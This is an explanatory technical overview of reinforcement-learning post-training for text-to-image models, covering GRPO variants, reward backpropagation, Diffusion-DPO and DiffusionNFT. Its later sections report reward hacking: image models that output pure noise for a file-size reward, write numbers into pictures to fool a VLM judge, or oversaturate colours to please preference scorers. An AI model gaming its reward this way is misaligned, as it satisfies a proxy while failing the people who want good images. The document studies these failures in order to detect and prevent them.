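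| Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.67 |

Every step of the last picture gets an advantage of 1.67, and every step of the first gets −1. Partial credit makes intermediate rewards like these common when training on GenEval. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), the released code averages the credits for objects, colours and positions.

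*CANDOR* (2026) points out that the released code also departs from the published formula by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. This matters when a group's scores are almost equal. If three pictures score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the published formula gives the last picture an advantage of 1.73. With a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.3, its advantage is 0.025. Anyone who reimplements the method from the published formula will therefore give much more weight to tiny differences that may only be noise in the scorer.

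The full objective averages the clipped term over all pictures and steps, then subtracts a KL penalty. Computing this penalty takes little compute because two Gaussians of equal width differ only in their means.

Drawing the groups takes much of the computing time, so Liu and colleagues draw training pictures in 10 steps and use the normal 40 only for the finished model. The 10-step pictures have visible colour drift and blurred detail, but GRPO only requires a comparison of the pictures within each group. The change made training over four times faster and left the final reward the same. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent benefit and sometimes slowed training.

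### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, separately on three rewards. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, above GPT-4o's 0.84. Accuracy in drawing requested text rose from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. The GenEval gains were largest where the base model was weakest:

| GenEval task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
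| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The training prompts came from the same templates as the GenEval test prompts, with duplicates removed, and the same kind of detector supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain could be specific to GenEval. But the model also learned something about counting. After training on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy at drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

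DanceGRPO appeared at about the same time and uses the same conversion to a random sampler. According to *JKO-GRPO* (2026), it also uses the same update, but it starts all pictures in a group from the same noise and includes only some of the denoising steps in the objective. Sharing the starting noise makes sense because any difference in reward must then come from the noise added during the steps, which is the part that training can use. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO perform similarly. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports HPSv3 scores on the model FLUX.1 Dev of 13.80 for the base model, 14.90 after Flow-GRPO and 15.08 after DanceGRPO.

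### One score for many steps

Both methods give every step in generating a picture the same advantage. Suppose the early steps place four mugs correctly and the late steps smear their handles. A reward that only counts the mugs gives the picture the full score, so training reinforces the smearing as strongly as the placement. Working out which steps contributed to the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

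Luo and colleagues tried to measure how often steps receive the wrong credit. They compared pairs of paths on 400 prompts, using a preference model that can judge half-finished pictures. Of the steps the model judged better, 37% belonged to the picture with the worse final score, and of the steps it judged worse, 44% belonged to the picture with the better final score. They describe this as about half of all steps, but the figures are closer to two in five. They also say elsewhere that quality estimates for half-finished pictures are biased, which applies to this measurement too.

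Giving every step equal credit is less harmful than it looks from these numbers. A step that helps turns up more often in high-scoring pictures, so its average advantage is positive, while the advantages of irrelevant steps average out to zero. If we ignore clipping, the gradient is therefore correct on average. But it is noisy, so training needs many more pictures to separate the helpful steps from the irrelevant ones. A better way of assigning credit should therefore mainly make training faster or steadier.

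#### Grouping steps into chunks

Luo and colleagues' remedy, GCPO, still gives every step equal credit, but it groups consecutive steps into chunks and treats each chunk as one action. A chunk's importance ratio is the geometric mean of its steps' ratios. If two steps have ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, both get a weight of √(1.2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.04, which smooths out the fluctuations between them. GCPO sets the chunk boundaries according to how quickly the latent is changing, so that steps with similar behaviour stay together.

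GCPO reached an HPSv3 score of 15.24, or 15.37 when it also trained more often on the noisy early chunks. The advertised gain of "up to 43%" compares the higher-scoring version's improvement over the base model (1.57 points) with Flow-GRPO's (1.10 points). DanceGRPO is the stronger baseline, and GCPO's improvement is 23% larger than DanceGRPO's with the extra training on early chunks and 12% larger without it. How the steps are grouped into chunks also matters, since fixed chunks of four steps did no better than DanceGRPO.

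A user study on 40 prompts gives GCPO less support than it seems to. Reviewers preferred a GCPO picture 72.5% of the time, but two of the three pictures came from versions of GCPO, so random choices would have given 67%. The extra sampling also sometimes damaged the structure of a picture, and it brought the GenEval score back down from 0.69 to 0.67.

#### Different goals for different stages

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that the final score shouldn't guide every step. Their method, SGPO, splits the drawing process into three stages based on the noise level and how quickly the picture's match with the prompt is changing. The early stage rewards distance from the starting noise, which encourages the model to move away from it quickly. The middle stage uses the preference score, plus a bonus for changes that improve the match with the prompt. The late stage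 penalises distance from the picture the pretrained model would have drawn.

The time needed to reach a PickScore of 22.2 fell 37%, from 10.41 hours to 6.59. Yan and colleagues also report an average gain of 26.7% in reward scores, but percentage gains in preference scores mean little because such scores have no natural zero.

The stages account for only part of the time saved. A version with the same exploration bonus at every stage cut the time to 8.02 hours, achieving well over half of the total reduction. The late-stage reward also keeps the model close to its starting point, so any improvement in image quality may come from that constraint rather than from better credit assignment.

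#### Reusing good pictures

A third approach leaves the credit noisy but reuses good pictures. Flow-GRPO discards its pictures after every round, even the rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best path for each prompt in a buffer. When a stored prompt comes up again, the group contains one old picture, and the current model generates the rest.

Old images come from an older model, so their importance ratios need correcting. Comparing the current model directly with the older one caused clipping to discard over 40% of the old samples. Zhang and colleagues keep the usual per-step ratio for clipping and multiply the whole term by a single correction for the complete path, which reduced the clipped share to 11.8%. They also have the current model redraw the last steps of each old path, because the noise added there is so small that a slight change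 in the mean changes the probability enormously, and a few such steps could dominate the correction.

The measured savings are the largest of the three. On average OP-GRPO reached Flow-GRPO's final results in 34.2% of the training steps:

| Task | Training steps | Flow-GRPO | OP-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, best | OP-GRPO, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,020 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Text accuracy | 720 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
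| PickScore | 720 | 22.19 | 23.27 | 23.32 | 23.64 |

The best results barely differ on the first two tasks, so the benefit is mostly speed. The benefit also depends on all the safeguards. Training diverged without the path correction and became unstable when the old last steps were kept.

#### Branches and regions

Other methods try to measure credit directly. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several branching methods, which complete the same half-finished picture in different ways. The completions share everything up to the branch, so any difference in their scores must come from the steps after it. One of these methods, BranchGRPO, reportedly improved alignment by 16% over DanceGRPO and cut training time by 55%. DenseGRPO instead predicts the clean picture at every step, scores each prediction, and credits each step with the change in score. It raised GenEval from 0.71 to 0.74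 but required many more calls to the scorer.

None of this identifies which part of the image was responsible for the reward. If a sign reads "PHARNACY", the same negative advantage applies to the wrong letter, the seven correct ones and the sky behind them. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) observes that earlier remedies mostly distinguish between steps and overlook regions, and it splits the probability of each step into parts for different regions of the image. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* takes a similar approach to lettering and directs the penalty at the defective text.

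### Settings, and signs of a bad choice

The published settings are a reasonable place to start. The values below for noise, steps, group size and KL weight come from Liu and colleagues, and those for clipping, learning rate and guidance are from Black and colleagues.

| Setting | Published value | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level a | 0.7 | At 0.1 the reward rises slowly. Far above 0.7 the pictures fall apart and the reward drops to zero |
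| Denoising steps in training | 10 | At 40 training reaches the same reward several times more slowly. At 5 the gain in speed is unreliable |
| Group size | 24 | In small groups, all pictures often get the same score, which gives no training signal |
| KL weight β | 0.04 for GenEval and text, 0.01 for PickScore | Too low, and quality or variety falls as the reward rises. Too high, and the reward hardly moves |
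| Clip range ε | 0.0001 | Too wide, and training can suddenly collapse. Too narrow, and clipping discards most of the signal |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for the full network, 0.0003 for a small add-on (LoRA) | Too low for LoRA, and the model improves much more slowly than with full training |
| Guidance weight | 5, in both drawing and training | Without guidance in training, pictures deteriorate after the first round |

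Group size matters most for hard prompts. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 4 contains no success in 81% of cases, while a group of 24 contains none in 29%. Larger groups take proportionally more compute to generate, and these runs already need a lot of it. Liu and colleagues used 24 data-centre GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues say that such methods often need thousands of GPU hours.

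The choice of prompts can matter as much as any number in the table. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts of different difficulty, judged by how well the current model scored on them. Training on the easiest prompts made the model considerably worse, the hardest were barely better than a random selection, and those of medium difficulty helped most. Liu and colleagues had already weighted their GenEval prompts by hand, with seven prompts about position for every one about colour and none about single objects.

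Bu and colleagues also object that comparing pictures within a group rewards the best picture in a bad group and punishes the worst picture in a good one. As a compromise, they mix in a comparison with the model's average score across recent prompts. This second comparison reflects overall progress, but it brings back the problem that per-prompt comparison was meant to solve, since even an excellent picture for a hard prompt may score below the general average.

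The reward can rise even when training is going wrong, so it helps to log the importance ratio too. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, *GRPO-Guard* found that the ratio's average drifts below 1 during training. The clipping range stays centred on 1, so it no longer restrains updates evenly in both directions. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) deals with a related problem. The ratio behaves unevenly across denoising steps, so one clip range may be too loose for some and too tight for others. Another warning sign is a growing share of clipped samples, which suggests that the data has become too old. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, replaying old pictures for 5% of samples sped up training modestly, while replaying them for 25% made training faster but less stable, and sometimes it diverged.

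## Other ways to train on a reward or on preferences

DDPO and Flow-GRPO learn only from the number the scorer returns for each picture, so they need many pictures. One alternative is to differentiate the scorer. Another is to learn from choices people have already made, and a third is to add noise to the scored pictures and train on them much as in pretraining. Autoregressive image models can use GRPO almost as language models do.

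### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

Preference models such as PickScore are neural networks, so a program can calculate how the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The chain rule carries this information back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights of the image model:

∂reward/∂weights = ∂reward/∂image · ∂image/∂weights

Training moves the weights a little in this direction. It doesn't need advantages, importance ratios or a random sampler, because the derivative gives a direction of improvement for a single picture.

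The second factor takes more memory to compute, because the sampler runs the network about 50 times and differentiating through it normally means storing the intermediate results of every layer at every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that one step of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, so the full chain needs about 1 TB. Their method, AlignProp, trains a LoRA add-on with 800,000 parameters instead of the network's 800 million, which halves the memory. It then stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed, which reduces the total to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

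ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, avoids backpropagating through most of the denoising chain. They predicted the clean image at each of 40 denoising steps and scored the predictions. Up to step 15 all the scores were low, but from step 30 they generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore denoises without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the clean image from there, scores it, and passes the gradient back through that one prediction. To limit overfitting, it also continues ordinary pretraining on a set of 625,000 images. On real users' prompts, people preferred ReFL's images to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 58.8% of comparisons. Reward-weighted training made the model worse, with its images preferred in only 39.5%.

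*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes DRaFT, which can follow the gradient through all 50 denoising steps or only the last few. Fewer steps worked better, and the last step alone gave the best reward for the computation. One reason is that gradients grow as they pass through many steps. If each step stretched the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by 117. Clark and colleagues also found that a gradient through more than 30 steps was nearly at right angles to the gradient through the last step. The DRaFT-LV variant adds fresh noise to the finished picture, denoises it again, and adds the resulting gradient to the first one. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast for roughly 10% more computation.

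The last step only touches up detail, yet training on it can change a whole picture because every step uses the same weights, so a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching on the trained weights for only part of the drawing process. The weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially.

Researchers disagree about how far back the gradient should go. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone very unstable, while Clark and colleagues found it best. Prabhudesai and colleagues chose a random length between 0 and 50 steps for each update and reached a reward of 3.30 on HPSv2, against 2.91 with one step and 3.14 with ten. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compared all three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported yet another ranking.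 The score on HPSv2.1 rose from 23.6 to 35.0 with ReFL, but only to 26.9 with DRaFT-LV and 24.9 with AlignProp. The ranking evidently depends on the settings, so developers have reason to tune the gradient length themselves.

There is more agreement about speed. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO did. They compared against corrected DDPO results because the original ones came from a faulty implementation. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four GPUs. That target is modest, since the untrained model already scored 2.74, but AlignProp also scored higher after 100 epochs, with 3.30 against DDPO's 2.87.

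All these methods need a reward with a useful derivative. A score that counts mugs or misspelt letters jumps between values and is flat in between, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Sometimes a smooth substitute exists. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores to add strawberries to a fruit bowl. They also replaced JPEG file size with a measure of how much a differentiable version of the compression changed the picture. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes another option, training a second network to imitate a reward that has no derivative. The image model can then exploit the second network's errors as well as those of the original reward.

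### Do gradients invite exploitation?

A gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, whether or not the change improves the picture. Suppose that near some picture the score is a weighted sum of 3 million pixel values between 0 and 1, and that each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving every value up or down by 0.001 at random typically changes the score by about 0.002. Raising the values with positive weights by 0.001 and lowering the others by 0.001 is just as invisible to a viewer, but it increases the score by 3.

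Adversarial attacks on image classifiers work this way, and Kim and Sim argue that reward hacking is closely analogous. A method that uses the reward's gradient directly calculates a pattern that raises the reward, while a policy-gradient method has to find parts of that pattern by chance in its random samples.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. Clark and colleagues used a classifier as the reward and trained the model to draw a mouse that the classifier would label as a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. With the aesthetic reward, the gradient methods first improved the pictures and then collapsed to very similar high-scoring images. Randomly switching off 95% of the units in the aesthetic predictor didn't prevent this. When the gradient ran through the whole chain, AlignProp collapsed within two epochs and then drew the same image for every prompt.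 Its developers introduced the random gradient length to deal with this, but still list overoptimization of imperfect rewards as a limitation.

However, an attacker can adjust each picture separately, while training changes weights that all pictures share. A pattern therefore helps only if it raises the score of many pictures. Policy gradients also move towards higher reward, though more noisily, so they may reach the same flaws after longer training. A faster rise in reward doesn't always produce worse pictures. In a study with 500 responses per question, people judged AlignProp's images better in quality than DDPO's 82.4% of the time, although AlignProp had reached a higher reward. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of training at equal reward, using human judges.

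### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy depends on how abruptly the score changes around a picture:

sharpness = score of the picture − lowest score within a small distance of it

If two nearly identical pictures score 30 and 22, the higher score probably reflects something other than visible quality. Kim and Sim tracked sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2. Sharpness correlated negatively with scores from two preference models that weren't part of the training reward, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the measurements come from successive points in training, and sharpness could have risen while the other scores fell without one causing the other.

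RSA-FT trains on roughly the lowest score among images close to the generated one, instead of the generated image's own score. It moves the finished image a short distance in the direction that lowers the score fastest and takes the gradient there. It also shifts the image model's weights in the direction that lowers the score, so an improvement has to hold under small changes to both the image and the weights. The scorer doesn't need retraining.

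The table shows results on the HPSv2 test prompts, first without flattening and then with it. DRTune, a related method, computes gradients for only a tenth of the denoising steps.

| Method | HPSv2.1, the training reward | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
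| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |

The last two ImageReward results come from the paper's supplement, because the main table gives 1.45 for DRTune where the text gives 0.90.

Flattening raised every score, including the training reward, so it did more than restrain optimisation. But these runs showed little reward hacking to begin with. Only AlignProp's PickScore fell below the base model's, and ImageReward rose with every method even without flattening. AlignProp also improved the most, and its run without flattening had barely raised the training reward, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation.

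In a human study on two larger models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, the 17 participants also preferred the flattened version. They chose it in 57% to 65% of comparisons of visual quality and 57% to 68% of comparisons of how well the picture matched the prompt. Kim and Sim consider the study too small for definite conclusions. Flattening kept ReFL's images closer to the base model's but moved DRTune's slightly further away.

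Kim and Sim suggest that averaging the score over random nearby pictures might work as well as searching for the worst one. Policy-gradient training may already benefit from similar averaging, because it uses many noisy samples and a narrow spike in the score affects few of them.

### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs

Diffusion-DPO learns from recorded human choices between two pictures for the same prompt, without running a scorer or a sampler during training. DPO needs the probabilities of whole outputs, which are hard to compute for a diffusion model. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that Diffusion-DPO works around this by first replacing the loss over whole denoising paths with an upper bound made of single steps, and then replacing the probability of each step with a denoising error. The idea is that a network that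 assigns a picture a high probability should be good at removing noise from it.

For each update, the training program picks a pair and a noise level and adds noise to both pictures. The model and the frozen reference model then each guess the noise. If e is the squared error of a guess, the loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also sets out, is

loss = −log σ( −k · [ (e_model − e_ref) on the preferred picture − (e_model − e_ref) on the rejected picture ] )

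Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and k combines the strength β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The loss is low when the model improves on the reference more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

Suppose k is 50 and the reference has an error of 0.30 on both pictures. At first the model is identical to the reference, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the model's error on the preferred picture to 0.28 and raises it on the rejected picture to 0.31, the bracket becomes −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03 and the loss drops to 0.20.

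This loss can improve even as the model gets worse at denoising both pictures. If the errors rise to 0.32 on the preferred picture and 0.40 on the rejected one, for example, the bracket in the same formula is −0.08 and the loss falls to 0.02. Developers should therefore log the error on preferred pictures separately.

Another limitation is that the data set is fixed, so the model never receives feedback on its own current pictures and can't learn that a new habit is a mistake. Diffusion-DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still learn to favour looks over correctness from the same biased pairs that mislead preference models.

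### DiffusionNFT: training on the forward process

DiffusionNFT collects fresh pictures and scores them, as Flow-GRPO does, but then trains in almost the same way as pretraining. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, start by drawing a group of pictures for each prompt and turning each raw score into a number r between 0 and 1:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · clip( (score − group mean) / Z, −1, 1 )

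Z is a scaling factor, such as the standard deviation of all the rewards. For scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 with Z = 0.3, the values of r are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.

The program then mixes fresh noise into each finished picture, which is the forward process from pretraining, and calculates the true velocity v. It forms two predictions from the model being trained and the older copy that drew the pictures:

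v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_model

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_model

In these formulas β is a mixing weight and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. The two predictions lie on opposite sides of v_old, so if the model moves v⁺ in one direction, v⁻ moves equally far in the other. The loss compares both with the true velocity:

loss = r · ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − v‖²

For a good picture, r is close to 1 and the first term dominates, so training pulls the model's prediction towards the velocity that leads to that picture. For a bad picture, the second term pulls v⁻ towards its velocity and thereby pushes the model's own prediction away. At the start of an update, when the model still equals the older copy, the push is proportional to

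(2r − 1) · (v − v_old)

An average picture, with r = 0.5, has no effect. The four pictures above get weights of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1. These match the GRPO advantages for the same scores, except that clipping reduces 1.67 to 1. After the update, the older copy moves part of the way towards the new model and generates the next batch.

The push away from bad pictures seems essential, because Zheng and colleagues report that training collapsed when they used only the positive part. This may help explain why reward-weighted regression did poorly compared with DDPO, since it also trains on a weighted denoising loss but never gives bad pictures a negative weight.

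The program stores only finished pictures, whereas Flow-GRPO has to store every step of the path. The program can also use any sampler, including fast deterministic ones, because it never needs the probability of a step. Zheng and colleagues argue that this avoids the systematic errors of methods that approximate probabilities, such as Diffusion-DPO. They also trained without classifier-free guidance, so the network doesn't have to run a second time with a blank prompt.

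DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 0.95. Part of DiffusionNFT's gain only recovered what guidance would have provided, because the same base model scores 0.63 with guidance. However, the finished model no longer needs guidance. Across four tasks, Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO.

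*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* applies it to two strong open models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Although DiffusionNFT is efficient, it can exploit a flawed reward as readily as any other method that trains on fresh scores.

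### GRPO for autoregressive image models

When a model generates an image token by token, GRPO needs no random sampler or denoising approximation, because each visual token is an action with a known probability. An image made from a 24 by 24 grid of tokens is an episode of 576 actions. The credit assignment problem remains, because a token that spoils a hand gets the same advantage as the tokens that form a good sky in the same image.

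Models that produce both text and images can write a plan before drawing. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro, an open model of this kind that researchers have also used to study reward hacking. The model first writes a description of the picture. The program then appends this plan to the prompt and adds a marker that starts image generation. GRPO trains the model on the text and image tokens together, using the score of the finished picture. A plan therefore gets a high advantage if it leads to a better picture than the other plans in the group, and nobody has to write example plans or grade them.

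Planning helps most when the prompt doesn't name what the picture should contain. Given a prompt for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, the trained model worked out in text that this meant a tulip and then drew one, whereas the original Janus-Pro failed. For "a pig on the bottom of a train", the plan had the pig lying down, which turned a confusing prompt into a scene the model could draw.

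Jiang and colleagues compute the reward by averaging the scores from several models, including a preference model, an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture. They use several partly to make any single one harder to exploit. For a prompt with a spatial relation, the detector's score is 0.6 times a position score plus 0.4 times the share of requested objects it finds. They also average the loss over all tokens so that very long plans don't distort the training.

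Jiang and colleagues report that their finished system outperforms the original model, Janus-Pro, by 13% on T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of objects and attributes, and by 19% on WISE, which tests world knowledge. These gains combine the effect of planning with the effect of reinforcement learning on the drawing itself.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarises the practical differences.

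| | Reward gradients | Diffusion-DPO | DiffusionNFT | GRPO on visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | About 1 TB for a full chain, 15 GB with LoRA and recomputation | Model and reference, but no scorer | Model and older copy, and only finished pictures | Token sequences and their probabilities |
| Speed | Over 25 times faster than DDPO in two comparisons | No time spent on drawing or scoring | 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO | Each picture requires every token in turn |
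| Fresh samples | Yes | No | Yes, though from a slightly older copy | Yes |
| Reward | Differentiable scores | Choices between pairs | Any score | Any score |
| Main weakness | Can follow invisible flaws in the scorer and collapse | No feedback on current mistakes | Collapses without the negative term | Same credit for every token |

The speeds can't be put in a single ranking because the gradient methods were compared with DDPO on early versions of Stable Diffusion, while DiffusionNFT was compared with Flow-GRPO on a newer model. The speeds also describe how quickly each method raises its proxy reward, and a faster method reaches overoptimization sooner.

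ReFL or DRaFT is a good first choice for a developer with a small budget and a differentiable preference model, provided they stop training early and check the pictures with a different scorer. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the LoRA weights after training preserved performance on a second scorer better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Diffusion-DPO suits a team that has many human choices but lacks the compute to generate and score new pictures throughout training. For counting, lettering or a scorer that returns only a number, DiffusionNFT has the best reported efficiency among the diffusion methods. Teams with an autoregressive model can use GRPO directly, and having the model write a plan first is worth testing when users' prompts require reasoning.

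## What a hacked reward looks like in the images

Reward hacking usually produces flaws that anyone can see, such as glaring colours, an empty background or an extra leg. The flaws depend largely on which reward the model was trained on, so a few images are often enough to work out what went wrong.

### Pure noise and a misspelt number

When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, the model began by adding sharp edges and fine noise to its animals. With more training the animals disappeared and only noise remained. Noise compresses badly, and the reward didn't require a recognisable animal. When they rewarded small files instead, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever was left.

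The other early case involved a VLM judge. The prompts asked for a number of animals, and the reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description of the picture. The model started writing the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA counted such text as evidence of the requested number, so the picture scored well despite the wrong count. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Presumably a few early pictures contained letter-like marks by chance and scored slightly higher, and training reinforced the marks until they resembled words.

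A counting prompt also caused problems when ImageReward was the reward. Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts and checked it with the LAION aesthetic predictor. Within 25,000 reward queries, the aesthetic score dropped for one of the prompts, "four wolves in the park". They had no automatic way to stop training in time, so they looked through the checkpoints and took their example images from the last one before the images deteriorated.

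### One model trained on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model with about one billion parameters, separately on four rewards: the preference model HPS (version 2), the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. All runs used the training prompts from T2I-R1 and lasted about 3,000 steps. They plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its metrics began to collapse shortly afterwards.

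Each run improved its own reward and closely related scores, while other scores got worse. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM lowered the preference and aesthetic scores. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which weren't part of any reward, didn't rise consistently in any run.

The changes in the images fit these scores. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but objects were less accurate and more often in the wrong place. Training on the detector and ORM produced plain scenes with the requested object in the centre. This makes sense for a detector, since a busy background adds nothing to the score and can hide the object. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong.

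All four runs produced images with distorted structure. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably measures whether an object is whole.

It is less clear that training caused this damage. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports faithfulness scores from EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a VLM as judge. The untrained model scored 0.764, and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. Realism, as judged by GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark, improved in every run, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. So the small model probably drew many broken objects from the start, and training on the rewards did not correct them.

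The larger Janus-Pro-7B provides better evidence of reward hacking. Training with HPS raised its aesthetic score on WISE from 0.553 to 0.653, but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. Training with the detector also lowered realism slightly, to 0.517, while ORM raised it to 0.580. Realism may fall more in a better base model because it starts higher.

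### Scorers that miss broken objects

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A scorer received one point for rating the artifact-free image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Artifact-free image higher | Tie | Image with artifacts higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
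| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Reward models with similar accuracies can fail in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, but when their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. Training on them therefore does little to penalise broken objects. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA gave the image with artifacts the higher score in about 60% of pairs, so optimising either could make artifacts more common. With 202 pairs, the result for HPS cannot be distinguished from chance.

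For one pair of images, from a prompt asking for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS scored the image with artifacts slightly higher than the clean one (0.336 versus 0.329). Grounding DINO and ORM each scored the two images the same.

### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward, the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose, asks the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of both answers:

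score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the score is 0.75. For the shoes and chair, the clean image scored 0.75 and the other 0.27.

The VLM's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. The program tries a question on labelled images, collects the mistakes, generates new wordings that address them, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The final question lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. This took only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept those images separate from the 202 test pairs, so accuracy on new images could be lower than 80%.

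They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and to the full T2I-R1 reward. These are the WISE scores for the 1B model, without ArtifactReward and then with it:

| Training reward | Realism | Consistency with the prompt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
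| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

Realism rose in every case. The aesthetic score fell only where HPS was part of the reward, and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the drop does not mean the images got worse. In the 7B model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the untrained model's 0.547, and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582.

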